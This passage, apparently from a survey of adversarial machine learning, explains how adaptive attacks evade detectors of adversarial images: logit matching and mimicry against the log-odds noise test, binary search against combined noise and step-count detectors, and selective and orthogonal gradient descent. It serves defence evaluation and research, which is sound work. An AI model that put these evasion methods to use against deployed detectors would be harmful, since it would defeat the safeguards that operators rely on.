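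Even the averaged loss is a poor match for the test. It favours a wrong label that holds with high confidence on the noisy copies, while the test measures how far the scores move between the original and the copies. Suppose the wrong class leads by 20 logits on the image and by 12 on its noisy copies. The attack scores well on its loss, but the 8-logit shift would probably get the image flagged. A lead of 4 that shrinks to 3.5 would be much harder to detect, but the loss doesn't steer the attacker towards it.

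Roth and colleagues tried computing gradients through the test, but this worked less well than the averaged loss. This could mean that the test is hard to evade, or only that this version of the attack was hard to optimise. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the dropout detector also looked weak until they changed its loss.

All of these attackers had the network's weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) found no earlier study of the log-odds test against black-box attackers. It suggested that an attacker who doesn't know what the test measures might still get past it by sending queries and adapting to the answers. White-box attackers had already succeeded. In July 2019, Hosseini and colleagues improved the test's detection rate by adding a trained classifier, then got past the improved test with adversarial images that copied the logits of normal images.

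## Matching the logits of a normal image to pass the noise test

The log-odds test compares a network's scores on an image with its scores on noisy copies of that image, and an attacker can set both. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by rearranging the test's formula, and used the result to design an attack that the test never detected. They got past all thirteen published defences in their study, including this one.

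### Splitting the shift in two

For an image x with predicted class y, the mean log-odds shift for another class i is the average, over random noise η, of the change in the logit gap between the two classes. The gap on the original image does not depend on the noise, so it comes out of the average:

shift = s₁ + s₂

s₁ = E[ Z(x + η)ᵢ − Z(x + η)_y ]

s₂ = Z(x)_y − Z(x)ᵢ

Here E stands for the average over noise. The term s₂ is the predicted class's lead over class i on the image itself, so it is never negative. The term s₁ is class i's average lead over the predicted class on the noisy copies. It is negative while the predicted class stays ahead and positive if noise usually puts class i in front. To pass, an image needs a small sum for every class i. (The test also standardises each shift, but this only subtracts one fixed number and divides by another.)

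In the earlier cat example, cat led dog by 3.0 logits on the image and by 0.8 on average across the noisy copies. So s₂ was 3.0, s₁ was −0.8 and the shift was 2.2.

In a linear model the noise averages out, so s₁ always equals −s₂ and the shift is zero. In a real network, noise usually removes part of the lead, and the test measures how much. The table uses invented numbers to show how different images do on the test with a threshold of 2.0.

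| Image | Lead without noise (s₂) | s₁ | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 5.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 |
| Minimal-distortion attack | 0.1 | +2.4 | 2.5 |
| High-confidence attack | 20.0 | −12.0 | 8.0 |
| High-confidence attack, averaged over noise | 25.0 | −20.0 | 5.0 |
| Attack that copies a normal image's logits | 5.0 | −3.9 | 1.1 |

A minimal-distortion attack such as Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 fails because noise pushes the scores back towards the correct class, which makes s₁ large and positive. The wrong class's lead is close to zero, so s₂ adds almost nothing.

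High-confidence attacks such as PGD fail on s₂ because they keep increasing the wrong class's lead after the label has flipped. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) found that PGD raised the mean logit in most cases on ImageNet's validation images. A higher mean is different from a larger lead, but it does show that PGD leaves the logits in an unusual range. The paper cites this "fingerprint" as a reason to build detectors on logits, but an attacker who knows about it can choose a different objective.

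### What averaging over noise can fix

Random noise makes an attacker's gradients unreliable, because each draw gives a slightly different one. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging. Anish Athalye and colleagues proposed it for systems that apply a random transformation to an input before classifying it, and it works for any loss L that depends on a random draw r:

∇ₓ E[L_r(x)] = E[∇ₓ L_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L_rⱼ(x)

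The gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can draw n random values, compute a gradient for each and take the mean. The random error shrinks with the square root of n, so 100 draws give a tenth of the error of a single draw. The attacker then uses the averaged gradient in PGD as usual.

EOT gives the attacker a good gradient for any loss, but the attacker still has to choose the right loss. The averaged classification loss that Roth and colleagues used in their adaptive attack lowers s₁ but does not limit s₂, as the fourth row of the table shows. In that row, noise removes a fifth of the lead, as it does for the normal image, but the lead is five times as large, so the shift is too.

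Roth and colleagues took their attack from Carlini and Wagner's work on the dropout detector. High confidence helps the attacker against that detector, because a network that is extremely confident on every dropout draw shows almost no variation, but it hurts the attacker against the log-odds test. Tramèr and colleagues found it common, among the defences they studied, for researchers to reuse an attack that had beaten an older defence without working out how to change it for the new one.

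### Copying the logits of one image

An attacker needs an image that is about as confident as a normal one and about as stable under noise. Tramèr and colleagues first controlled the confidence. For each class t they picked a normal image x_t and recorded its logits. To attack an image of class y, they chose some other class t and ran PGD within the budget to minimise

‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖₂²

which is the squared distance between the two sets of logits. They call this a "logit-matching" attack. It is a variant of a 2016 attack by Sara Sabour and colleagues, which makes the network's internal representation of one image resemble that of another.

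Suppose the normal image is a cat with logits of 8 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, and that partway through the attack a photograph of a dog has logits of 12, 2 and −1 for the same classes. The network already classifies the photograph as a cat, and ordinary PGD would keep raising the cat logit. Logit matching instead reduces the squared distance between the two sets of logits, currently 16 + 1 + 4 = 21, by lowering the cat logit and raising the other two.

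Matching the logits also controls all the gaps between classes at once. If the adversarial image's logits end up a distance d from the normal image's, each gap differs from the normal image's by at most √2 · d, so a distance of 0.5 keeps every gap within about 0.7 logits of its normal value. This helps the attacker because the test checks all nine other classes on CIFAR-10, and tuning κ alone controls only the gap to the runner-up.

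Tramèr and colleagues tried the attack on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, using Roth and colleagues' released code and the wide ResNet for which they had claimed a 71.4% detection rate. The attack fooled the classifier every time. The test detected 17% of the examples with a single source of Gaussian noise, and 10% with ten sources of Gaussian and uniform noise at different strengths.

The ten-source version did worse even though it needs thousands of noisy copies to classify one image. As with combined squeezers in feature squeezing, each added source can raise a false alarm on a normal image, so the operator has to loosen the thresholds to keep the false positive rate fixed.

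These detection rates correspond to undetected success rates of 83% and 90%. The averaged-loss attack by Roth and colleagues had reached at most 29% on the same type of network with the same budget. The matching attack did not use noise, so it controlled s₂ but not s₁.

### Adding noise to the right objective

Tramèr and colleagues then brought s₁ under control by applying EOT to the matching objective instead of the classification loss. One way to write the combined objective is

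‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖₂² + E‖Z(x′ + η) − Z(x_t)‖₂²

The second term also pushes the logits of the noisy copies to match those of the normal image. The attack still fooled the classifier every time, and the test detected none of the examples.

A detection rate of 0% is below the false positive rate, so the test flagged normal images more often than attacked ones. The objective may explain why. If both of its terms reached zero, the logits would be the same with and without noise, and every shift would be zero. Normal images shift a little because noise makes the network less certain about them, so an attacker who gets even part of the way to zero produces images that are more stable than normal ones. In the earlier example, normal cat images had an average dog shift of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a shift of zero standardises to −1.2, well below the threshold of 2.0.

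None of this required a new technique, since PGD, EOT and the idea of copying another image's representation all predate the log-odds test. The original evaluation lacked an objective that matched the test. Tramèr and colleagues remark that the original paper reported little beyond detection rates. Separate figures for s₁ and s₂ on normal and attacked images would probably have shown that the adaptive attack left one of them uncontrolled.

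### Copying the average of a class

Hosseini and colleagues had independently published a very similar attack in 2019, which they arrived at by first building a better detector. For each image, they took the network's ten logits and the ten average logits over 256 noisy copies, and fed these 20 numbers to a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained this second network to distinguish normal images from adversarial ones. It can reproduce the log-odds test exactly, so it should do at least as well, and it can also detect anomalies unrelated to the direction of the shift.

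The attack, which they call logit mimicry, copies what this detector reads. For each class t, they averaged the logits over normal validation images that the network assigns to t, once without noise and once with it:

h_t = E[ Z(x) ] and h′_t = E[ Z(x + η) ]

They call these averages the class's logit profiles. The attack then minimises

0.25 · ‖Z(x′) − h_t‖₂ + 0.75 · ‖Z(x′ + η) − h′_t‖₂

so that the adversarial image resembles the average normal image of class t both before and after noise. Tramèr and colleagues copied a single image, and their noisy copies aimed at the same logits as the clean one. Hosseini and colleagues gave the noisy copies a separate target, which allows for the small drop in confidence that normal images show.

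If the match were perfect, the image's shift for class i would be the gap in h′_t minus the gap in h_t, which is the average shift of normal images assigned to class t. The log-odds test subtracts almost the same number when it standardises, so the standardised shift would be about zero for all nine classes.

They tested the attack on ResNet-56, a CIFAR-10 network with 92.7% accuracy, using 1,000 test images, 50 steps of targeted PGD and a budget of 8/255. For comparison, they ran PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss and κ = 50, and a version that also averages the loss over ten noisy copies. Every attack fooled the network on more than 99% of images. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false positive rate. The noise is Gaussian, and its strength is given as the standard deviation on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

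| Detector | Noise strength | Carlini-Wagner loss | Carlini-Wagner loss, averaged over noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test | 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| Log-odds test | 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Log-odds test | 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Log-odds test | 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |
| Trained classifier | 0.01 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained classifier | 0.1 | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
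| Trained classifier | 1 | 99.7% | 81.6% | 0.2% |
| Trained classifier | 10 | 99.0% | 92.0% | 0.1% |

The rows with the strongest noise show the role of s₂ most clearly. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 turns about 92% of the pixel values fully black or fully white once they are clipped to the valid range. The noisy copies are then little more than static, so s₁ should be nearly the same for any image with a given label, and the test can only measure the lead on the original image. It still caught 98.6% of the examples made with κ = 50, presumably because the attack then aims for a lead of 50 logits. Averaging the loss over noise barely helps here, since noise this strong hides any perturbation of 8/255.

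The averaged attack did much better against the log-odds test at a noise strength of 0.1. The test caught only 3.6% of these examples at a 1% false positive rate but 48.8% at a 5% rate, so nearly half of them fell between the two thresholds. An attack whose objective is only partly right can therefore look like a success or a failure depending on the false positive rate.

Logit mimicry beat both detectors at every noise strength. At the 2.2% detection rate, the image service with 1,000,000 normal images and 100 adversarial ones would get about 50,000 alarms, of which about two would be genuine. About one flagged image in 22,700 would be adversarial, compared with about one in 10,000 among all images, so an operator would do better to review images at random than to review flagged ones.

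The attack also stops the defense from using noise to recover the original label. Unlike with the Carlini-Wagner examples, no noise strength made the correct class the most probable one.

### Retraining the detector

A defender can respond by training the detector on the new attack. Hosseini and colleagues tested this by replacing the Carlini-Wagner examples in the training data with mimicry examples, using the same 20-number classifier and a noise strength of 0.1. The new detector caught 62.7% of mimicry examples at a 5% false positive rate and 26.6% at a 1% rate.

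The mimicry examples were probably recognisable because they were too typical. The attack sends every image with the same target class towards the same two profiles, whereas normal images of a class scatter widely around them. An attacker could avoid this clustering by copying a different normal image each time, although Hosseini and colleagues did not try that. They attacked the new detector directly instead. If p is the probability that the detector gives to the image being normal, they minimised

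0.25 · (mimicry loss) + 0.75 · (−log p)

This attack fooled the network on every image, and the detection rate dropped from 62.7% to 1.7%.

They then repeated the cycle 25 times. In each round they attacked the current detector, then trained it for five more epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 of the resulting examples and 1,000 normal images. The final detector caught 83.1% of examples from the original mimicry attack, but only 2.9% from a new attack aimed at it. The 25 rounds of training had raised the detection rate by 1.2 percentage points against an attacker who adapts to the latest detector.

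| Detector, at a 5% false positive rate | Original mimicry attack | Attack aimed at this detector |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once on mimicry examples | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Retrained for 25 rounds | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one network, one dataset and one small type of detector, and longer training with more examples per round might have done somewhat better. But no amount of training can enable a detector that reads only these 20 numbers to distinguish two images that share them. If the attacker can make an altered image of a dog produce the same numbers as some normal image of a cat, the detector has to accept both or flag both. The retraining also left the classifier unchanged, so whatever allowed an attacker to reach those numbers in the first round was still there in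 the last.

### Attackers without the network's weights

Both attacks use gradients, which the attacker needs the network's weights to compute. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Kaleel Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences, including the log-odds test, against attackers without the weights. These attackers had some or all of the training images and could send inputs to the defended system, which returned a label or marked the input as adversarial.

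The attacker first sends the training images to the system and records the labels. They train a substitute network on these labels, use its gradients to create variations of the images, and send those for labelling too. After four rounds, they run a standard attack on the substitute and submit the resulting images to the system. The attacker discards any image that the system marks as adversarial, so the detector reduces the data available for building the substitute. The attacker does not try to control the mean log-odds shift.

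The strongest attack on an undefended network was the momentum iterative method, which is BIM with a running average of past gradients. The table shows the share of this attack's untargeted examples that the system stopped by labelling them correctly or flagging them.

| Dataset | Training images the attacker has | No defence | Log-odds test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 79.3% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 25.9% | 57.8% |
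| Fashion-MNIST | 1% | 47.5% | 54.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 11.1% | 13.5% |

Compared with no defence, the test raised the share of adversarial examples stopped by 19.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. These figures are averages over five attackers who had between 1% and 100% of the training images. The CIFAR-10 result was one of the two best among the nine defences. Even so, an attacker with all the training images succeeded undetected about 42% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 86% on Fashion-MNIST.

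The gain also came with a drop in accuracy on normal images of about 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 points on Fashion-MNIST, which means that the test flagged roughly 23% and 19% of the normal images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The fairest comparison uses a weaker attacker from the same study, who trains the substitute on the original labels and never queries the system, so the defence does not affect how the examples are made. From the published figures, the test flagged about 38% of this attacker's examples that fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier and about 2% of those that fooled the Fashion-MNIST one, so on Fashion-MNIST it was much more likely to flag a normal image than a successful attack.

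Part of the weakness comes from how Mahmood and colleagues reimplemented the test. They used one type of noise and calibrated the test on CIFAR-10 PGD examples with a maximum perturbation of 0.005, about a sixth of 8/255. When they set its thresholds for a nominal false positive rate of 1%, accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images was 0.3% because the test flagged almost all of them. The original test's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was at most 1.4%.

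But the type of attack may matter too. An example made on a substitute network has to fool a target network whose gradients the attacker never had. The examples that succeed may be less finely tuned to one image and one network, so they should also respond less to noise.

Mahmood and colleagues left out attackers who only query the system and don't build a substitute model, because earlier work had found that even slight randomness in a system's answers can stop such attacks. This reasoning only partly applies to the log-odds test. The test takes the label from the image without added noise and uses noise only to decide whether to accept it, so the answers are random only for images close to the detection threshold. How well the test withstands these attackers is still an open question.

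### A property that classification does not need

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the test's failure to its reliance on a property that is not "tied" to how classification works. A network has to give the correct class the highest score to classify well, but it does not need to respond differently to noise on normal and misclassified images. Training does not enforce that difference. It appeared in examples from standard attacks because of what those attacks optimise, and an attacker can remove it while keeping the wrong label.

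Counting the attacker's options shows how much freedom this leaves. For a small change Δ to an image, the logits change approximately linearly:

Z(x + Δ) ≈ Z(x) + JΔ

where J is the matrix of slopes, with one row for each logit and one column for each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, copying a chosen set of logits means satisfying ten equations with 3,072 unknowns. Unless the rows of J happen to be redundant, there is an exact solution for any target, with 3,062 dimensions to spare. Copying the average logits under noise as well adds ten more equations and leaves 3,052.

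Whether a solution fits within the perturbation budget depends on how steeply the logits change with the image. On the normally trained networks in both studies, a budget of 8/255 was enough. Adversarial training makes the logits harder to move, and Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to work poorly on networks trained that way. On a normally trained network, checking another statistic of the logits adds only a few more equations to a problem with thousands of free dimensions.

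## Detectors that combine several tests, and attacks on all of them at once

Adding a second test to a detector helps only if adversarial images that pass the first tend to fail the second. This was not true of the squeezers that He and colleagues attacked together, because an image deep inside the wrong class can pass all of them. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, combined a noise test with one that flags those deep images, and argued that an attacker cannot pass both.

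### Stable under noise, but easy to attack

Random noise rarely changes a normal image's label, but a gradient attack changes it within a few steps. Yu and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial example usually lacks one of these two properties. A minimal-distortion example is easy to push back across the decision boundary, but noise also tends to change its label. A high-confidence example keeps its label under noise but lies so far past the boundary that a further attack needs many steps.

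Their detector therefore attacks every image it receives. It takes three measurements, where h(x) is the vector of softmax probabilities:

Δ = ‖h(x) − h(x + η)‖₁, with Gaussian noise η of standard deviation σ

K_t = the number of gradient steps that move x into one chosen other class

K_u = the number of gradient steps that move x into any other class

The detector flags the image if Δ > t₁, K_t > t₂ or K_u > t₃. Yu and colleagues set σ to 0.1 on ImageNet but only 0.01 on CIFAR-10, where their network tolerated less noise. The ImageNet detector allows up to 200 steps for K_t and 1,000 for K_u, and keeps both attacks within 0.03 of the image in L∞. Yu and colleagues chose the three thresholds so that the whole detector flags 10% or 20% of normal images, but they do not list the values. Both rates are far above the 5% target used for feature squeezing, and they acknowledge that the measurements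 vary too much among normal images to separate them more cleanly from adversarial ones.

The detector is also slow. It takes about five seconds to check a normal ImageNet image, nearly all of it spent on K_u, so checking the image service's 1,000,000 normal images would take about 58 days on one such machine.

### The original adaptive attack

Against static attacks with a budget of 0.03 on ImageNet, the detector caught 97.6% of PGD examples and 98.1% of Carlini-Wagner examples at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 66.9% and 30.4% for feature squeezing.

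Yu and colleagues then built an adaptive attack in stages. The first version fooled the classifier while keeping the average Δ over noise draws small. After about 100 steps, the adversarial images' Δ had fallen into the normal range, so the noise test alone could no longer detect them. Around then, their K_t began to rise above its normal range, and by 400 steps the K_t ranges of adversarial and normal images barely overlapped.

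The full attack adds terms for the step counts and minimises λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄:

- L₁ pulls the prediction towards the original probabilities with the correct class and the target class swapped, so that the wrong label is about as confident as the right one was.
- L₂ is the average of Δ over noise draws.
- L₃ is low if a single gradient step towards another class nearly reaches it.
- L₄ is low if a single gradient step away from the current label nearly changes it.

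The last two terms contain a gradient, so their gradients are slow to compute. Yu and colleagues approximated them with BPDA, which took 14 seconds per image. Computing them exactly took 31 seconds and gave similar detection rates. They raised λ until the attack fooled the classifier on nearly every image, and allowed L∞ perturbations of up to 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255. The table shows detection rates on ImageNet at a 20% false positive rate.

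| Attack loss | Learning rate | Noise test alone | K_t alone | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 68.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 71.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 80.9% |

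With a low learning rate the attack failed the noise test more often, and with a high one it failed the step-count test. Feature squeezing caught at most 0.3% of adaptive examples on the same network. During the attack, L₂ returned to its starting level while L₃ stayed high, and Yu and colleagues concluded that the criteria are "mutually exclusive". After trying variants with a smaller budget, without the step-count terms and without a target class, they suggested that their attack might be the best possible gradient attack on the detector.

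Even on these figures, the defence was weak. In the worst case it detected 49% of adversarial examples, leaving an undetected success rate of about 51%. At a 20% false positive rate, the image service would get 200,000 false alarms and 49 genuine ones, or about one genuine alarm in 4,100. On CIFAR-10, worst-case detection was 37% at a 20% false positive rate and 19% at a 10% rate. Yu and colleagues recommend against using the detector on datasets like CIFAR-10, where images lie further from the boundary and networks tolerate less noise.

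### Walking back from a deep example

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that one optimiser could minimise four terms at once with a single adjustable weight. They also found it odd that, in the published results for a budget of 0.1 and a 10% false positive rate, the detector missed 8.5% of static PGD examples but 32% of static Carlini-Wagner examples. The choice of loss usually changes an attack's success by a few percentage points at most.

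The gap arose because the code's version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign, so its steps varied in length. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient can be close to 1 when two classes nearly tie and 0.00001 or less when the network is confident. The detector used the same version to count steps, so a confident image could need hundreds of steps to cross a boundary very close to it, and K_t and K_u partly measured confidence instead of distance. The detector's designers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left out the sign on purpose, but Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with it.

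Their own attack drops the four-term loss. It first runs 100 steps of ordinary PGD, with the sign, to get a high-confidence adversarial example x′, which passes the noise test and fails the step count. It then searches the straight line between that example and the original image x:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

The interpolated image is the original photograph at α = 0 and the deep adversarial example at α = 1, and it crosses the decision boundary somewhere in between. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 1,000 values of α and kept any image that passed all the tests. This search sometimes missed solutions that a finer one found. It also took several minutes per image because the detector runs PGD inside each check.

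They replaced it with a binary search. If the midpoint passes the noise test but needs too many steps, it is too deep and the search moves towards the original image. If it fails the noise test but passes the step-count test, it is too shallow and the search moves towards x′. If it fails both, the attack starts again from a new x′. Under the original budget, this attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with a detection rate of 0% on both.

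### Why the two demands did not conflict

If the decision boundary is flat, a misclassified image can pass both tests when its distance past the boundary falls within a certain range. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise test accepts images at least 0.15 from the boundary, and the step-count test accepts images at most 0.30 from it. A normal image 0.2 from the boundary passes both tests. A misclassified image 0.2 past the boundary also passes, because it has the same flip probability and needs the same number of steps to cross back.

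Binary search finds such an image quickly. Suppose the original is 0.2 short of the boundary and the deep example is 2.0 past it. The point x_α is then 2.2α − 0.2 past the boundary, and the acceptable values of α run from about 0.16 to 0.23. The search tries α = 0.5 (depth 0.90, too deep), 0.25 (depth 0.35, too deep), 0.125 (depth 0.075, too shallow) and 0.1875 (depth 0.21), which is within the range.

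The operator cannot close this gap by tightening the thresholds, because most normal images have to pass both tests, and so the accepted range of distances must include those at which normal images lie. That range might still have contained no misclassified images, since real boundaries curve and, as the adversarial cone showed, a misclassified image need not respond to noise like a normal image at the same distance. However, the attack found a misclassified image within the range for almost every image. Yu and colleagues had measured a conflict between L₂ and L₃ as their optimiser followed them, but the binary search used neither.

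Tramèr and colleagues attacked within the original budget of 0.1, which often leaves visible distortion. The earlier four-term attack did worse at a budget of 0.03, where the detector caught at least 57% of its examples on ImageNet at a 20% false positive rate. The binary search has no published result at 0.03. The geometry gives no reason to think the smaller budget would make the detector effective, since the interpolated image needs a smaller change than the deep one. Tramèr and colleagues also left open whether logit matching, which beat the log-odds test, would work.

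### When a weighted sum misses a solution that exists

Evading a detector means meeting two conditions at once: a wrong class t from the classifier, and a detector score g below the threshold, taken here as zero. Gradient descent needs a single number to minimise, so most adaptive attacks use a weighted sum,

L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′)

where L is the classification loss. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. The sum keeps rewarding progress on a condition that the image already meets, so the attack can spend its budget making the detector extremely comfortable with an image that the network still classifies correctly. They call this "perturbation waste".

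The sum can even fail with a perfect optimiser. Suppose that the budget allows only three images, that both objectives have to be below zero, and that they take these values:

| Image | Classifier objective | Detector objective | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | +4 | Wrong label, flagged |
| B | +4 | −10 | Correct label, accepted |
| C | −1 | −1 | Wrong label, accepted |

Only C is a successful attack. Its weighted sum is −1 − λ, while A's is −10 + 4λ and B's is 4 − 10λ. C's sum is lower than A's only if λ is above 1.8, and lower than B's only if λ is below about 0.56. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the minimum is always A or B. An evaluator who tried a hundred values of λ would find only inputs that fool the classifier or evade the detector, but not both, and might conclude that the detector resists attack.

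C can lose because each objective keeps counting after it falls below zero. If each stopped counting there, A would score 4λ, B 4 and C 0, so C would have the lowest score at every positive λ. The Carlini-Wagner loss similarly stops rewarding a lead larger than κ.

With a real optimiser, the weight also has to work throughout the search, even as the sizes of the two gradients change.

An attack that doesn't use a weighted sum can still waste its perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence by Yin and colleagues that adversarially trains one detector for each class and accepts an image only if the predicted class's detector gives it a high score. The original attack fooled the classifier first, then raised the highest detector score among all the wrong classes. That score might belong to a class the classifier had not predicted, in which case raising it did not help the attack.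 Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class, fooled the classifier into predicting it, and raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. With a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, their attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

### Following one gradient at a time

Bryniarski and colleagues propose two changes to PGD. Selective gradient descent drops the weight and works on whichever condition needs attention:

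step along ∇L if the classifier does not yet output t, otherwise along ∇g

This attack takes steps against the classifier only while the classifier does not output the target class. The gradients of the classifier and the detector often point in nearly opposite directions. When they do, each step against the detector undoes the last step against the classifier, and the search goes back and forth.

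Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of each step that would disturb the other objective. Let a be the direction that lowers the classifier's loss fastest and b the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest. While the classifier is still correct, the attack steps along

a − (a · b / b · b) · b

which is at right angles to b, so to first order the detector's score stays the same. Once the classifier outputs t, the attack swaps the roles of a and b.

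A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let b = (−1, 1) and let a point along (2, 1). The two directions partly conflict, because the dot product of (2, 1) and b is −1. At one stage of the search, the classifier's gradient is large and a = (8, 4). With λ = 1, the weighted sum is (7, 5). Its dot product with b is −2, so a step along it raises the detector's score. At another stage, the classifier's gradient is tiny and a = (0.02, 0.01). With the same λ, the sum is (−0.98, 1.01). Its dot product with a is negative, so the step raises the classifier's loss instead.

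The orthogonal step is (6, 6) in the first case and (0.015, 0.015) in the second. Both point along (1, 1), which makes progress against the classifier without changing the detector's score. Once the classifier is fooled, removing the part of b that lies along (2, 1) gives (−0.6, 1.2), which lowers the detector's score without changing the classifier's loss. If a and b pointed in exactly opposite directions, the projected step would be zero and neither objective could improve without hurting the other. This can easily happen in two dimensions, but an image has thousands, and two gradients that conflict strongly still leave many directions that affect only one objective.

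Bryniarski and colleagues tested both attacks on four published detectors. The honeypot defence plants small patterns in the network during training to lure gradient attacks, and flags images that produce activations similar to those of the patterns. Dense layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's inner activations. The sensitivity inconsistency detector resembles feature squeezing. It compares the classifier's prediction with that of a second network that first applies a wavelet transform to the image. The last detector uses steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in images, and examines the statistics of differences between neighbouring pixels.

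The table gives the share of images that the network assigned to a randomly chosen target class and the detector accepted, at a 5% false positive rate. The first three detectors ran on CIFAR-10 and the steganalysis detector on ImageNet.

| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Best attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
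| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not tested | 98.8% | 100% |

Even when each detector flagged half of all normal images, the best attack at 8/255 still succeeded undetected on 62% to 98% of images. The honeypot and dense layer detectors' designers confirmed that the new examples evaded their systems. The steganalysis result is less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final classifier, which has no useful gradient, with a small neural network.

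Neither attack was always better. Orthogonal steps did less than half as well as selective ones on dense layer analysis at the small budget, and Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying the method blindly to new defences. An evaluator should therefore run both, plus a weighted-sum attack, and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

A defender can try to train the detector against such attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats this as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector's weights to lower it. The result depends heavily on the attack used in training. For example, ME-Net, which Tramèr and colleagues also broke, deletes random pixels, reconstructs the image and classifies the result. Its designers trained one version on attacks that did not average over the random deletions.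 That version's accuracy under attack was 50% in their evaluation, but fell to 32% when Tramèr and colleagues added averaging to the attack. Ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture reaches more than 40%.

### Two 2026 studies of the trade-off

Two recent studies report the trade-off between attack success and evasion that a weighted sum can produce. Kalita and Singh tested it on the score that measures how stable a prediction is under six mild changes. Penalising instability let the attacker evade the detector but greatly lowered the attack success rate. Kalita and Singh present the score as useful against attackers who ignore it, state that an attacker who targets it can evade it, and do not treat the drop in success as a defence.

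Their result shows that an attacker can remove the signal, but not how much success the attacker has to give up, because the penalty may have reduced success more than necessary. The score combines the share of the six changes that keep the label with the average change in confidence. The share is based on a count, so it has no useful gradient, and one of the six changes, JPEG compression, needs a stand-in such as BPDA. An attacker could pass the whole test by making the wrong class hold with high confidence under all six changes, since the score doesn't penalise an image for being too stable. A stronger evaluation would average the classification loss over the six changes, stop penalising instability once the score passes the threshold, and report the undetected success rate at a fixed false positive rate.

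Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, draw a stronger conclusion from a similar experiment. They study robot controllers that predict a short sequence of compressed future video frames before choosing an action. An attacker changes the camera image slightly to corrupt that prediction. They measure the corruption as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the corrupted and clean predictions, so 0 means no effect.

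Their detector uses the model's own denoiser, the component that turns noise into predicted frames. It runs the denoiser on the finished prediction at three small noise levels and measures how strongly the denoiser would still change it. Natural predictions need little change. For static attacks with budgets of 0.2 and 0.4, the detector separated clean from corrupted predictions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The adaptive attacker minimises

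−corruption + λ · detector score

and Chen and colleagues report four values of λ:

| λ | Detector score | AUROC | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.562 | 1.00 | 0.279 |
| 0.5 | 0.407 | 0.88 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.345 | 0.31 | 0.156 |
| 8 | 0.337 | 0.06 | 0.064 |

They conclude that the defence holds, because evasion and corruption "cannot both be met". They argue that a corrupted prediction lies outside the set of natural futures, so a prediction that stays inside that set is not corrupted.

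The row for λ = 2 undercuts this conclusion. Its AUROC of 0.31 means that the detector tended to rate the attacked predictions as more natural than the clean ones, so it had already failed, yet the attack kept more than half of its original corruption. The remaining corruption of 0.156 is a cosine similarity of 0.844. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected any prediction whose similarity to the clean one was below 0.9, or below 0.8 for larger budgets. A prediction at 0.844 would fail the first limit and pass the second. Whether the attacker has "surrendered" corruption therefore depends on how much corruption does harm, which the adaptive experiment does not measure.

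The table also shows that the attack wastes some of its perturbation. Clean predictions have an average detector score of 0.369, and the attacker only needs a score of about that. The attack's score is 0.345 at λ = 2 and 0.337 at λ = 8, so it used perturbation to lower a score that was already below the clean average. An attack that stopped at the detection threshold could use that perturbation to increase corruption instead. The highest corruption that passes the detector is probably between 0.156 (at λ = 2) and 0.241 (at λ = 0.5), and possibly higher.

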